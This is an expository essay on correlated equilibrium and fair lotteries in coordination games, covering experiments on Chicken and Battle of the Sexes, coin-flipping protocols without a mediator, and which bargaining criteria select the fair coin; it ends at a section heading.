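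People may refuse to commit, however. Experimenters at Lancaster University used a game whose only Nash equilibrium pays 3 to each player. They offered pairs a lottery that picked, with equal probability, this equilibrium or one of two unequal outcomes, and that paid more on average. Both players accepted in only 31 of 480 cases, and acceptance fell over time. People did choose the same lottery when they decided individually between it and a certain payoff. Pairs may have refused partly because committing pays only if the other player commits too, and the unequal outcomes may also have put people off. Players who toss a coin in Battle of the Sexes don't have to commit, since they can see the result before deciding whether to follow it.

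Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, gives a more abstract argument for testing obedience after the signal arrives. He looks for a rule that lists the acceptable devices for every game, and he imposes three main requirements:

- Consistency: a device that is acceptable in two games with the same actions is also acceptable if chance decides which of them the players face.
- Consequentialism: giving an action a second name makes no difference, provided that both names carry the same information about the other players.
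- Rationality: the device never recommends an action if some other action does better whatever the others do.

Brandl adds that every game must have at least one acceptable device, that mixtures of acceptable devices must be acceptable, and that the list must respond continuously to the payoffs. Correlated equilibrium is the only rule that meets all these requirements. Nash equilibrium fails the mixture requirement. Both players choosing X is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing Y, but a coin toss between the two is not, because it correlates the players' actions.

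Coarse correlated equilibrium is the only rule left if the two names for an action may carry different information and the rationality requirement applies only to actions that beat all others. The axioms therefore show that players must give up the freedom to act on what a signal reveals if they use this looser concept, not that the concept is a mistake.

### Public and private signals

Both players see the result of a coin toss, but in some games they can do better if each sees only part of the result. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Duffy and Feltovich used payoffs from Chicken, with neutral labels for the actions.

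| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| Straight | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each player wants to do the opposite of the other. The game has two unequal equilibria and a mixed one, in which each player goes straight with probability 2/5. The mixed equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of 5.4 and leads to a crash 16% of the time. A public coin toss between the two unequal outcomes avoids the crash and raises each player's expected payoff to 6.

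The players would both prefer to swerve and get 7 each, but a public signal cannot recommend that, because a player who knows the other will swerve does better by going straight and getting 9. With a public signal, each player knows what the other has heard, so the recommended outcome must itself be a Nash equilibrium. A public device can therefore only mix Nash equilibria, and the highest equal payoff it can reach is 6.

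A private device can sometimes recommend that both players swerve, because a player who hears "swerve" does not know what the other heard. Aumann's example assigns probability 1/3 to both players swerving and 1/3 to each of the two unequal outcomes. A player who hears "straight" knows that the other heard "swerve", and gets 9 by obeying instead of 7. A player who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard "swerve" or "straight", so swerving gives (7 + 3)/2 = 5 on average and going straight gives (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5. Both players do best to obey, and each expects (7 + 3 + 9)/3 = 6⅓.

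Suppose that, with probability p, the device recommends that both players swerve, and that the remaining probability is split equally between the two unequal outcomes. If a player hears "swerve", the chance that the other has heard it too is s = p/(p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p). Swerving is at least as good as going straight if 7s + 3(1 − s) ≥ 9s, which means s ≤ 3/5, so p can be at most 3/7. At this limit, each player expects 7 × 3/7 + 6 × 4/7 = 45/7, or about 6.43, which is the best equal payoff of any correlated equilibrium in this game.

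The extra payoff makes the agreement more fragile. With the best device, a player who hears "swerve" is exactly indifferent, so going straight becomes the better choice if they suspect at all that someone who hears "straight" might swerve. With equal thirds, the agreement holds if no more than one in five of those who hear "straight" swerve instead. With the public coin, the player told to swerve should still do so even if the other player, told to go straight, would swerve half the time.

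Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma tested such a private device in 2007, in a version of Chicken with larger numbers. Each unequal outcome paid one player 48 and the other 9, mutual caution paid 39 each, and mutual aggression paid 3 each. Their device recommended each unequal outcome with probability 0.375 and mutual caution with probability 0.25. If both players obeyed, each had an expected payoff of 31.125, compared with 28.5 from a public coin. People followed about 80% of the recommendations in the main version, according to Duffy and Feltovich, and earned less than the expected payoff from full obedience.

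Cason and Sharma then tested why people resist private recommendations. When people played against a computer program that always followed its recommendations, they followed their own more often. That could have been because people don't mind unequal payoffs when the other player is a machine, so in another version a human received the program's earnings. People still followed the recommendations. Cason and Sharma concluded that people resist private recommendations because they doubt the other person will comply, rather than because they care how the payoffs compare.

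The payoffs under their device support this reading. If the other player follows the recommendations, a player told to be cautious has a 0.6 chance of facing an aggressive player and a 0.4 chance of facing a cautious one. The expected payoff is 9 × 0.6 + 39 × 0.4 = 21 from caution and 3 × 0.6 + 48 × 0.4 = 21 from aggression. Because the two are equal, any doubt that the other player would follow an aggressive recommendation was enough to justify disobeying the cautious one.

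Duffy and Feltovich thought Cason and Sharma were too pessimistic in concluding that players frequently reject recommendations. In their own experiment, 192 people, mostly Pittsburgh undergraduates, played Chicken for 40 rounds against changing opponents, with private recommendations in half of the rounds. Three of the four devices used to make recommendations were correlated equilibria, including one designed to include crashes among its recommendations. The fourth almost always recommended that both players swerve, and was not an equilibrium because anyone who expected the other to obey would do better to go straight.

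| Probability of both swerving, each unequal outcome, and a crash | Payoff if both obey | Recommendations followed | Expected by chance | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| 0, 1/2, 0 (coin toss) | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| 0, 2/5, 1/5 | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| 4/5, 1/10, 0 (not an equilibrium) | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

The column for chance shows how often players in the mixed equilibrium would match the device's recommendations by chance. People clearly used the two devices that were equilibria and paid well. They largely ignored the one that led to crashes and the one that gave them reason to disobey, so they weren't just trying to please the experimenters.

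Players often didn't follow the recommendations, and a device works only if both players do. Both members of a pair followed the coin toss only 45% of the time. Average earnings were 5.39 without recommendations, and the differences in earnings among the four devices were not statistically significant. Average earnings were highest with the simple coin toss, although a private device offered higher earnings in theory. That fits the calculation that players can have more doubt about each other and still benefit from following the coin.

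### Making a coin without a third party

The mediator in these experiments was a computer that everyone trusted. Two players without one can simulate a fair coin toss themselves. Each secretly picks 0 or 1, and they reveal their numbers at the same time. If the sum is even, they both go to X, which player 1 prefers, and if it is odd, they both go to Y.

The result is fair if at least one player picks at random. Suppose player 1 picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and player 2 picks 1 with some probability r. The sum is odd with probability ½ × (1 − r) + ½ × r = ½, whatever r is. A player who distrusts the other can therefore ensure a fair result by flipping a private coin to choose the number. Both players have a reason to do this, because player 1 wants an even sum and player 2 wants an odd one, so a player whose number is predictable will lose.

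Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. With larger numbers the method can generate other probabilities, and *Robust communication on networks* (2020) proves that two players can produce any distribution over finitely many outcomes this way. Theorists usually assume that the players can randomize as they please, but *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (2018) drops this assumption. If each player's private coin lands on 1 with probability 0.6, the sum is even with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so combining two biased coins gives a fairer one. But a player who knows the other's bias can pick a fixed number and win 60% of the time.

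The players must choose at the same time, because if player 1 announces a number first, player 2 can always pick the one that makes the sum odd. More generally, Wang, Rane and Ishwar showed in *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (2013) that which random draws players can safely make together depends on whether they may speak simultaneously or must take turns.

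People who communicate over a network may not be able to guarantee that each sends a message before receiving the other's. The computer scientist Manuel Blum devised a cryptographic substitute in the early 1980s. Player 1 picks a number and sends it in the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which player 2 can't open and player 1 can't alter. Player 2 then announces a number, and player 1 opens the envelope.

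Player 1 now learns the result first and can refuse to open the envelope after losing. Suppose player 2 responds by tossing a new coin alone. Player 1 wins the first toss half the time and the second toss in half of the remaining cases, so player 1's chance of getting X rises to 3/4.

Under the standard cryptographic definition of a fair coin flip, set out in *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (2021), an honest player must get a result even if the other player stops, and cheating must not raise the probability of either result noticeably above one half. As *Network Oblivious Transfer via Noisy Channels* (2025) recounts, Richard Cleve proved that no two-party protocol can fully meet this standard.

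Longer protocols reduce the advantage without removing it. *Estimating Gaps in Martingales and Applications to Coin-Tossing* (2019) proves that in any n-round protocol for a fair coin, someone who cheats only by stopping early can change the probability of an outcome by at least (1/48) × √(2/(n + 1)). For 99 rounds, that is about 0.3 percentage points.

In Battle of the Sexes, though, the players can simply agree that anyone who refuses to finish the toss loses it. Player 1 then gains nothing by leaving the envelope closed after losing, since both players go to Y either way. Player 2 doesn't know what is in the envelope when announcing a number, so quitting then only gives up an even chance of winning. The rule needs no more enforcement than the toss itself, because it is still an equilibrium for both to go to the favourite of the player who didn't quit.

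This remedy works because each player knows which result the other wants. Cleve's theorem concerns the harder case of an opponent who might want to bias the result in either direction. Wang, Rane and Ishwar likewise observed that protection against malicious players may be much stronger than rational players need.

Private devices are harder to replace. Two players can run a lottery in the open, but if they only talk, both know everything that has been said. Elchanan Ben-Porath pointed out in the 1990s that two players who rely on talk alone can reach only mixtures of Nash equilibria. The fair coin in Battle of the Sexes is such a mixture, but reaching Chicken's 45/7 requires something more, such as urns and balls that let the players draw recommendations privately.

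Larger groups can hide information from some of their members. In 1992 the mathematician Imre Bárány designed a procedure that replaces the mediator with private conversations between players. It draws one item at random from a finite list and sends each player the matching recommendation in disguise. For example, a list of seven items could reproduce a device with probabilities 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. Because the list is finite, the procedure can only produce probabilities that are fractions of whole numbers.

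Wang (2025), in *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator*, extended the result to any correlated equilibrium of a game with at least five players. Three of the players split the desired distribution into pieces and encrypt the recommendations. Two others add up random numbers contributed by all the players and reduce the total to a fixed range, much as the parity rule reduces a sum to even or odd. Because everyone contributes, no player can bias the total alone.

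The two players who know the total then pass on the encrypted recommendations, which only the intended recipients can read. An earlier method openly drew one of several simpler devices, so the players' expectations changed when they learned which one they had. Wang's method hides which device was drawn. The gain is mostly theoretical, because fractions can approximate a probability such as √2/2 as closely as anyone likes.

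### Agreeing on what the signal means

A coin helps only if both players read it the same way. In theory, a device that shows an @ or a # can support the same correlated equilibria as one that announces "X" or "Y", provided the players agree on which signal goes with which action. Duffy, Lai and Lim tested whether people reach that agreement.

They recruited 214 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology to play the 9/3 Battle of the Sexes for 60 rounds. In one version, the computer announced X or Y to both players before each round, with equal probability. In another it announced @ or #, and in a third it announced nothing. The instructions avoided the word "recommendation" and did not suggest that the announcements might be useful. Some participants kept the same partner throughout. The others were in groups of six, three in each role, and played with a randomly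 chosen member of their group in each round.

| Share of rounds in which pairs matched | X or Y announced | @ or # announced | No announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing partners, all rounds | 91% | 58% | 55% |
| Changing partners, last ten rounds | 99% | 67% | 60% |
| Fixed partners, all rounds | 86% | 92% | 87% |
| Fixed partners, last ten rounds | 88% | 100% | 80% |

With changing partners, participants who received announcements of X and Y earned 5.47 points per round on average, close to the 6 they would have earned by always matching. Symbols worked only slightly better than no announcements, and the difference was not statistically significant.

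By the last ten rounds, five of the nine groups that saw the symbols had developed a shared reading of them. Three played X after @ and Y after #, and two did the reverse. One group matched every time in those rounds. Of the other four groups, one came close to the mixed equilibrium, with player 1 choosing X 77% of the time and player 2 choosing it 26% of the time, compared with 75% and 25% in equilibrium. Another mostly settled on Y whatever the symbol, which suited the players who earned 9 there.

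Something similar happened in some groups without announcements. In one, 84% of the rounds ended with both players at X and none with both at Y, so their convention always favoured the same side.

The symbols leave the players with what Duffy, Lai and Lim call a secondary coordination problem. Playing X after @ and Y after # gives each player 6 on average, and so does the reverse. Neither player cares which reading they adopt, so this is a pure coordination problem. With a fair coin, the players still have to coordinate, but they now want the same thing, where before they wanted different things, and labels help much more with problems of that kind. When the announcements are X and Y instead of symbols, only one reading seems natural. No group or pair in the experiment settled on playing Y after hearing X and X after hearing Y.

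The device made no clear difference when people kept the same partner. Most pairs without announcements took turns, and two of the eight pairs that saw symbols ignored them and took turns too. With only eight or nine pairs in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Two of the nine fixed pairs that heard a clear announcement, X or Y, disregarded it and spent long stretches on one player's favourite outcome. One of these pairs later failed to match in any of the last ten rounds.

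Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy simulated simple learning agents in the same game and in Chicken. The agents learned to play correlated equilibria without knowing anything about the probabilities behind the announcements, and their behaviour resembled that of the human participants. Each agent kept a stock of 180 strategies, each consisting of a probability of following the announcement and a plan for what to do otherwise. After each round, the agent made small random changes to its strategies and then kept those that would have earned more in the two most recent rounds.

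In all these experiments, someone else supplied the device. Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues tested whether people could design one themselves, giving 100 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, five attempts at each of five games. A participant chose the probability of each combination of recommendations, and computer players followed the recommendations only if doing so was in their interest. If the players followed every recommendation, the designer's earnings rose with the expected payoff of the worse-off player. Otherwise, the designer earned nothing. The best design was therefore both fair and efficient.

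| Game | Designers who found the best device |
|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 79% |
| Matching Pennies | 73% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 37% |
| Chicken, two versions | 18% and 30% |

In Battle of the Sexes, the best device is a fair coin, and most people found it. In Matching Pennies, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so the best device mixes all four outcomes equally. In Chicken, more than nine in ten people designed a device that the players would follow, but these devices tended to recommend the cooperative outcome less often than they could have.

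In the Prisoner's Dilemma, many designers made a different mistake. They kept recommending mutual cooperation, although the computer players would never follow that recommendation. Anufriev and colleagues concluded that people found it fairly easy to randomize and correlate recommendations, but struggled when the outcome they wanted for the players was not one the players would choose for themselves.

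## Symmetric bargaining: why the criteria accept the same fair lottery

In Battle of the Sexes, with matches worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin gives each player 2.5 on average and the mixed equilibrium gives only 1.2. Players who choose independently can't do much better than 1.2 if they behave alike. Suppose each goes to their own favourite concert with probability p. They meet at each concert with probability p(1 − p), so each expects (3 + 2) × p(1 − p) = 5p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, where it is 1.25, half of what the coin gives. That choice of p is not an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to choose at random gets 1.5 on average by always going to their own favourite.

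The fair coin is one of many shared lotteries that both players would do best to follow. If a shared signal sends both to Bach with probability q and to Stravinsky otherwise, player 1 expects 2 + q and player 2 expects 3 − q. The table shows how some of these lotteries score on the four criteria, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point.

| Probability of Bach | Expected payoffs | Sum | Smaller gain | Product of gains | Smaller fraction of best possible gain |
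|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 3/4 | 2.75, 2.25 | 5 | 2.25 | 6.19 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.83 |
| 1/4 | 2.25, 2.75 | 5 | 2.25 | 6.19 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 2, 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |

The fair coin has the highest score in the last three columns, so the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky criteria all select it. The utilitarian sum is 5 for every lottery.

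### The averaging argument

This pattern does not depend on the numbers 3 and 2. It holds whenever the game and the criterion meet five conditions:

- If the players can get (a, b), they can also get (b, a), and they have equal payoffs at the disagreement point.
- The players can use shared lotteries, so the average of any two available payoff pairs is also available.
- The criterion is impartial, so it gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same score.
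- The criterion never scores the average of two equally good pairs below the pairs themselves.
- The score rises when both players gain.

For any available pair (a, b), the mirror image (b, a) is also available and has the same score. A coin toss between them gives each player an expected payoff of m = (a + b)/2, and by the fourth condition (m, m) scores at least as high as (a, b). So for every available outcome, some equal outcome is at least as good. By the last condition, the best equal outcome is the one with the highest payoff, so it is among the criterion's top choices. In Battle of the Sexes this outcome is (2.5, 2.5), since the payoffs never add up to more than 5.

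If a criterion always scores the average strictly higher when the two pairs differ, its only top choice is the highest equal outcome, because any unequal outcome scores lower than the average of itself and its mirror image. The egalitarian criterion meets this strict condition, since the average of two different numbers exceeds the smaller one. So does the Nash criterion, since m² exceeds ab by ((a − b)/2)². Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion, both players have the same best possible gain in a symmetric set, so equal fractions of it are equal gains. The utilitarian criterion meets only the weaker condition, because m + m equals a + b.

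The common disagreement payoff need not be zero. Each player can guarantee an average of 1.2 by going to their own favourite with probability 2/5, and some theorists would use that as the disagreement payoff. The criteria still select the fair coin flip, because the first condition requires only that the two disagreement payoffs be equal.

The argument also assumes that the criterion scores a lottery by the payoffs players expect before the draw. If a criterion instead scored each final outcome and averaged the scores, the coin would always tie with the two matches. For example, the product of payoffs is 6 at either concert, so its average under the coin is also 6.

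### Impartial criteria that don't single out the coin

Impartiality implies only that (3, 2) and (2, 3) have the same score. It doesn't determine how their average compares with them, so the argument above needs the fourth condition. Stastny and colleagues inferred from impartiality that all impartial welfare functions select the fair coin in symmetric games, but impartiality is not sufficient for that conclusion.

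A criterion that maximizes the better-off player's payoff is impartial, and its score rises when both players gain. But it scores each match at 3 and the coin at 2.5, so the fair coin ranks last among the lotteries in the table. Summing the squares of the payoffs also puts a match ahead of the coin, by 13 to 12.5, while summing their square roots puts the coin ahead, by 3.16 to 3.15. The utilitarian sum lies on the boundary between criteria that reward equality and criteria that reward inequality.

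Ruling out the principle of maximizing the better-off player's payoff takes a further assumption, even though few people would defend that principle as fair. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* starts from a test that almost everyone accepts, called Suppes-Sen dominance after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. One outcome dominates another if, with or without swapping the two players' payoffs, it is at least as good for both players and better for one. This test ranks (15, 10) above (1, 11), as before. But it can't rank the coin, which gives (2.5, 2.5), against a match, which gives (3, 2), because neither is at least as good for both players, even after swapping the payoffs.

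Mariotti proved that the test leads to the Nash criterion if the choice also can't depend on the units used to measure each player's payoffs. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, multiplying player 2's payoffs by 1.22 doesn't change any preferences, but Bach then gives (3, 2.44) and the coin gives (2.5, 3.05). The mirror image of the coin's payoffs is (3.05, 2.5), which is better than Bach for both players, so the coin dominates. A criterion that passes the test and ignores units therefore can't choose Bach in the original table either. For every other unequal lottery, some multiplier gives the same result. This argument supports the coin only for people who think payoffs can't be compared between players, and utilitarians think they can.

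### When two utilitarians miss each other

The utilitarian tie can cause a coordination failure even though both players follow the same impartial criterion. If player 1 always goes to Bach and player 2 always goes to Stravinsky, each is aiming for the highest possible sum, 5, but both get nothing. If player 1 always goes to Bach while player 2 follows the coin, they meet half the time, so player 1 expects 1.5 and player 2 expects 1.

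This weakens an assumption that Stastny and colleagues describe as minimal. They assume that the people who deploy AI systems will accept the fair coin in Battle of the Sexes because they know the risk of insisting on an equilibrium that no impartial welfare function would recommend. But someone who insists on Bach can cite the utilitarian criterion, which ranks Bach as highly as any other outcome.

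A simple tie-breaking rule solves the problem by choosing the most equal outcome among those with the largest sum. Stastny and colleagues come close to this rule when they explain that the coin is appealing because it both maximizes the sum and gives the players the same expected reward.

Utilitarians have their own reason to adopt the rule. If both players care only about the total payoff, they face a pure coordination problem with infinitely many equally good lotteries. The fair coin stands out because it is the only one that treats them equally, and a player using any of the other three criteria would also choose it. So a utilitarian who always follows the coin loses nothing by utilitarian standards and is more likely to coordinate with the other player.

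### What the criteria recommend without a coin

Without a common signal, the players can choose only among the two matches and the mixed equilibrium. Any criterion whose score rises when both gain ranks the mixed equilibrium last, and if it is also impartial, it ranks the two matches equally. The Nash product, for example, is 6 at Bach, 6 at Stravinsky and 0 after a mismatch, so two people who care only about that score are in effect playing Pure Coordination with payoffs of 6. Under every impartial criterion of this kind, the players should meet at either concert, but the criterion doesn't determine which one.

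Such players could use a label, as the friends in the railway station do. But people also care about their own payoffs, and they failed to coordinate using the labels X and Y when matches paid $5 and $6.

Luce and Raiffa doubted that a label could help the players coordinate, because any reason player 1 has for going to Bach has a counterpart that leads player 2 to Stravinsky. It seemed inevitable to them that both would lose. Schelling (1980), in a 1959 essay reprinted as an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, replied that this argument underestimates rational players. Any clue that leads them to the same concert must favour one of them, and players who see this have a reason to accept the smaller payoff when the clue favours the other player. He thought the hardest part was recognizing the need for a clue, and that finding one was then a practical matter. A label on one concert would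 be enough if both players noticed it.

### Two meanings of symmetry

The averaging argument needs both a symmetric set of payoffs and equal disagreement payoffs, and a game can have one without the other. Stastny and colleagues require only that the mirror image of every attainable payoff pair also be attainable. Yet they rely on Nash's 1951 theorem about symmetric equilibria, which guarantees an equilibrium with equal payoffs only if the game stays the same when the players swap places.

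Nash's proof uses a procedure that takes any combination of strategies and shifts probability towards actions that would give higher payoffs. A combination that the procedure leaves unchanged is an equilibrium, and a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that there is one. Because the procedure depends only on payoffs, it turns any combination that treats interchangeable players alike into another that does so. Nash could therefore apply Brouwer's theorem to those combinations alone, which proves that at least one of them is an equilibrium. But if the players aren't interchangeable, the proof gives no reason to expect an equilibrium that treats them equally.

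Suppose player 1 has a cinema ticket worth 1.5 to either player. Player 1 can now skip the concerts and use the ticket, or skip them and give it to player 2.

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Use the ticket | 1.5, 0 | 1.5, 0 |
| Give it away | 0, 1.5 | 0, 1.5 |

Every payoff pair, including those from mixed strategies, still has its mirror image, so the game is symmetric in the looser sense. This is true only because player 1 could give the ticket away, which would never be in player 1's interest. The players are not interchangeable, since one has four actions and the other has two.

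None of the equilibria in this game gives the players equal payoffs. The two matches are still equilibria, but the old mixed equilibrium is not, because player 1 prefers using the ticket to an expected payoff of 1.2. It is replaced by equilibria in which player 1 goes to the cinema and player 2 goes to Bach with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. With player 1 at the cinema, player 2 gets nothing at either concert and so has no reason to change.

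If the players fail to agree on a concert, player 1 can always use the ticket, so the natural disagreement point is (1.5, 0). The gains from agreement then look quite different for the two players.

| Outcome | Gains | Sum of payoffs | Smaller gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 1.5, 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fair coin | 1, 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Stravinsky | 0.5, 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

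The Nash and egalitarian criteria now select Bach for certain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion equalizes the fraction of their best possible gain that each player gets. The best possible gains are 1.5 for player 1 and 3 for player 2, so if q is the probability of Bach, the fractions are equal when (0.5 + q)/1.5 = (3 − q)/3. This gives q = 2/3, and each player gets 7/9 of their best possible gain. The utilitarian sum is still the same for every q. No criterion singles out the fair coin, although the players could still use it and both would do best to follow it.

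With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the criteria would again select the coin flip. So the players must also have the same view of what happens if they don't agree. Schelling noted that a payoff table does not usually specify this. Luce and Raiffa used the amount each player can guarantee alone, which assumes that players who don't communicate can't do any better.

Nash's 1950 definition of a symmetric bargaining problem avoids this difficulty because it measures each player's payoffs from the disagreement point, and the ticket game is not symmetric by that standard. A game that is symmetric in the strict sense also avoids it if the method for finding the disagreement point treats the players alike.

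### Must rational bargainers treat equal positions alike?

A self-interested player in Battle of the Sexes may not want to be impartial. Nash and Harsanyi both argued that rational players will still get equal payoffs when their positions are the same.

In the 1950 paper, Nash imposed conditions on the agreement that two highly rational people would expect to reach, rather than asking them to adopt a welfare function. One is that they don't settle for an outcome if a different one is better for both. Another, the symmetry axiom, is that they get equal payoffs if the available payoffs are symmetric. These two conditions are enough to select (2.5, 2.5) in Battle of the Sexes with lotteries. Nash justified the symmetry axiom as an expression of equal bargaining skill.

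Harsanyi's justification was that a rational bargainer won't expect an equally rational opponent to concede more than the bargainer would in the same position. Innocenti (2005) recounts in *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory* that Harsanyi also derived Nash's solution from a bargaining model the economist Frederik Zeuthen published in 1930. In that model, the player who is less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession.

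Suppose player 1 demands Bach and player 2 demands Stravinsky. Player 1 gets 2 by giving in and 3 if player 2 gives in, so holding out is worthwhile if the risk of ending up with nothing is below 1/3. Player 2's limit is also 1/3. If player 1 then offers a lottery with a 90% chance of Bach, which pays (2.9, 2.1), player 1's limit falls to 0.9/2.9, or 31%, and player 2's falls to 0.9/3, or 30%. Player 2 now has the lower limit and concedes next. If the concessions are small, the players approach the fair coin. The model assumes that both players use the same rule for conceding, but it does not assume an equal result.

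Schelling accepted that symmetric behaviour is consistent with rationality but denied that rationality requires it. Suppose two people can divide $100 if they agree on how to do it, and they readily agree that A will get $80 and B will get $20. B expected A to insist on $80, A expected B to accept $20, and each knew what the other expected. Since all these beliefs were correct and B would have gained nothing by demanding more, it is hard to say what mistake B made. If B had insisted on $50, someone's expectations would have been wrong, but an observer could not have said whose. Making symmetry part of the definition of rationality would make the unequal division irrational, but that assumes what Harsanyi needed to prove.

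One objection is that the players could never have arrived at such an arbitrary division, because the equal one stands out among the 9,999 ways to divide $100 to the nearest cent that give each person something. Schelling agreed that the players need a clue and that symmetry is a good one. But other clues can also guide them, such as a note on the blackboard that reads "A $80, B $20" or a report of how two earlier players divided the money. So which clue people follow is an empirical question.

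Schelling suggested that this explains the appeal of Nash's solution. Suppose two partners see a diagram of a bargaining problem and win identical prizes if they separately pick the same point on its boundary. Schelling guessed that they would choose Nash's point if nothing else stood out, because they need a rule that identifies a single point. Bargainers who expect each other to notice the same point may settle on it for that reason, whether or not they think it fair.

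Schelling also thought that perfect symmetry removes most of what makes bargaining interesting. If $100 goes to the fastest runner and everyone is known to run at the same speed, every race will end in a tie and nobody has a reason to run. Real bargainers can break the symmetry. If player 1 is the first to buy a non-refundable Bach ticket and show it to the other player, player 2 does best to go to Bach too, and player 1 gets 3 instead of an average of 2.5. Even if both players are equally likely to reach the box office first, the result is unequal, though both acted rationally.

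Without the axiom, the theory no longer gives a single answer. Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977), in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, dropped it and found a class of solutions. A well-known family of unequal solutions maximizes a weighted product, v₁ʷ × v₂¹⁻ʷ, where w represents player 1's bargaining power. In Battle of the Sexes, player 1 then gets 5w if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Any lottery between the two concerts is therefore the best one for some weight, and a weight of 0.6 is enough to justify always going to Bach.

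Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model is a partial reply to Schelling because it yields nearly equal payoffs without a symmetry axiom. The players take turns proposing a lottery, and each rejection multiplies the value of any later agreement by a number d below 1. Suppose the proposer gets x. The other player gets 5 − x and accepts if that is at least d × x, the value of rejecting and proposing next. The proposer offers no more than necessary, so 5 − x = d × x and x = 5/(1 + d). If d is 0.9, the first proposer gets 2.63 and the other player 2.37. If d is 0.99, they get 2.51 and 2.49.

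But the near-equality comes from assuming that the players are equally patient. If a round of delay reduces player 1's payoff by 1% and player 2's by 2%, player 1 can propose Bach for certain and player 2 will accept. Accepting gives player 2 a payoff of 2, while rejecting would give at most 1.99 after the delay. So a tiny difference in patience can shift the result from the fair coin to player 1's favourite.

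The dispute also matters to contractarians, moral philosophers who hold that moral rules are the ones rational, self-interested people would agree to in a bargain. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) uses a variant of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and others have used Nash's. Both solutions rely on symmetry to reach an impartial result. If rationality doesn't imply symmetry, these theories assume the impartiality they are meant to derive.

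A contractarian can reply that the bargain is hypothetical, so it has no blackboard notes, precedents or head starts, and a person in the same position as the other party has no reason to expect worse terms. This explains why B might refuse $20, but it doesn't show that B must, because if A is determined to have $80, refusing leaves B with nothing.

Part of the disagreement is about when two players are in the same position. The symmetries in Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) depend on what the players can tell apart, so once a note names A and B, symmetry no longer requires equal shares. Schelling's example then conflicts only with a stronger axiom, which requires equal treatment whenever the payoffs are symmetric, whatever else the players know.

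Later theorists mostly followed Harsanyi, and Innocenti found that his ideas were fully developed while Schelling's were not. Schelling's argument casts less doubt on the fair coin in Battle of the Sexes than on the claim that players will always use it. The coin is the only lottery that stands out if the players know nothing beyond the payoff table, but if they also know that everyone in their town goes to Bach, the payoffs may point to the coin and the local custom to Bach.

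## Symmetric games in which the criteria still conflict

Suppose the players in Battle of the Sexes can also go to a Mozart concert (M), where each gets a payoff of 2.4 if they meet. The game is still symmetric, because this payoff is the same for both players.

| | B | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| M | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2.4, 2.4 |

Meeting at Mozart is an equilibrium that gives the players equal payoffs without a lottery. A fair coin toss between Bach and Stravinsky gives each player 2.5 on average, so before the toss both prefer it to Mozart. Afterwards, the loser has 2 and would have done better at Mozart.

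### Equal chances or equal results

"Ex ante" means before a lottery is drawn, and "ex post" means after. The toss is fair ex ante, because the players have equal prospects, but not ex post, because one of them always ends up with more. A criterion can be applied ex ante, by scoring the players' expected payoffs, or ex post, by scoring each possible result and taking the average as the lottery's score.

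| Criterion | Toss, scored ex ante | Toss, scored ex post | Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Smaller payoff | 2.5 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Product | 6.25 | 6 | 5.76 |
| Smaller fraction of best possible gain | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

All four criteria select the toss ex ante. Ex post, the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky criteria select Mozart, and the Nash criterion would too if the payoff from Mozart were above √6 (about 2.45). Only the utilitarian choice is always the same ex ante and ex post, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) uses this fact in a proof about dividing goods of uncertain value.

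Under the egalitarian criterion, a lottery never scores higher ex post than ex ante, because the average of the smaller payoff is at most the smaller of the two average payoffs. A certain outcome has the same score either way. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) examines the same pair of scores for choosing the site of a shared facility, where a planner can minimize either the largest expected cost or the expected largest cost.

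The two kinds of fairness can conflict much more sharply than they do at the concerts. *Fair Division of Lotteries* describes an example in which one way of sharing the goods is envy-free ex ante, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's prospects to their own, but has less than a 1% chance of leaving nobody envious once the values are known. Another way isn't envy-free ex ante but has a 99% chance of leaving nobody envious.

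Both players would prefer the toss to Mozart, and their payoffs already reflect their attitudes to risk. A person who recommends Mozart therefore can't defend it as caution on the players' behalf, and has to argue that equal results matter enough to override what both of them want.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

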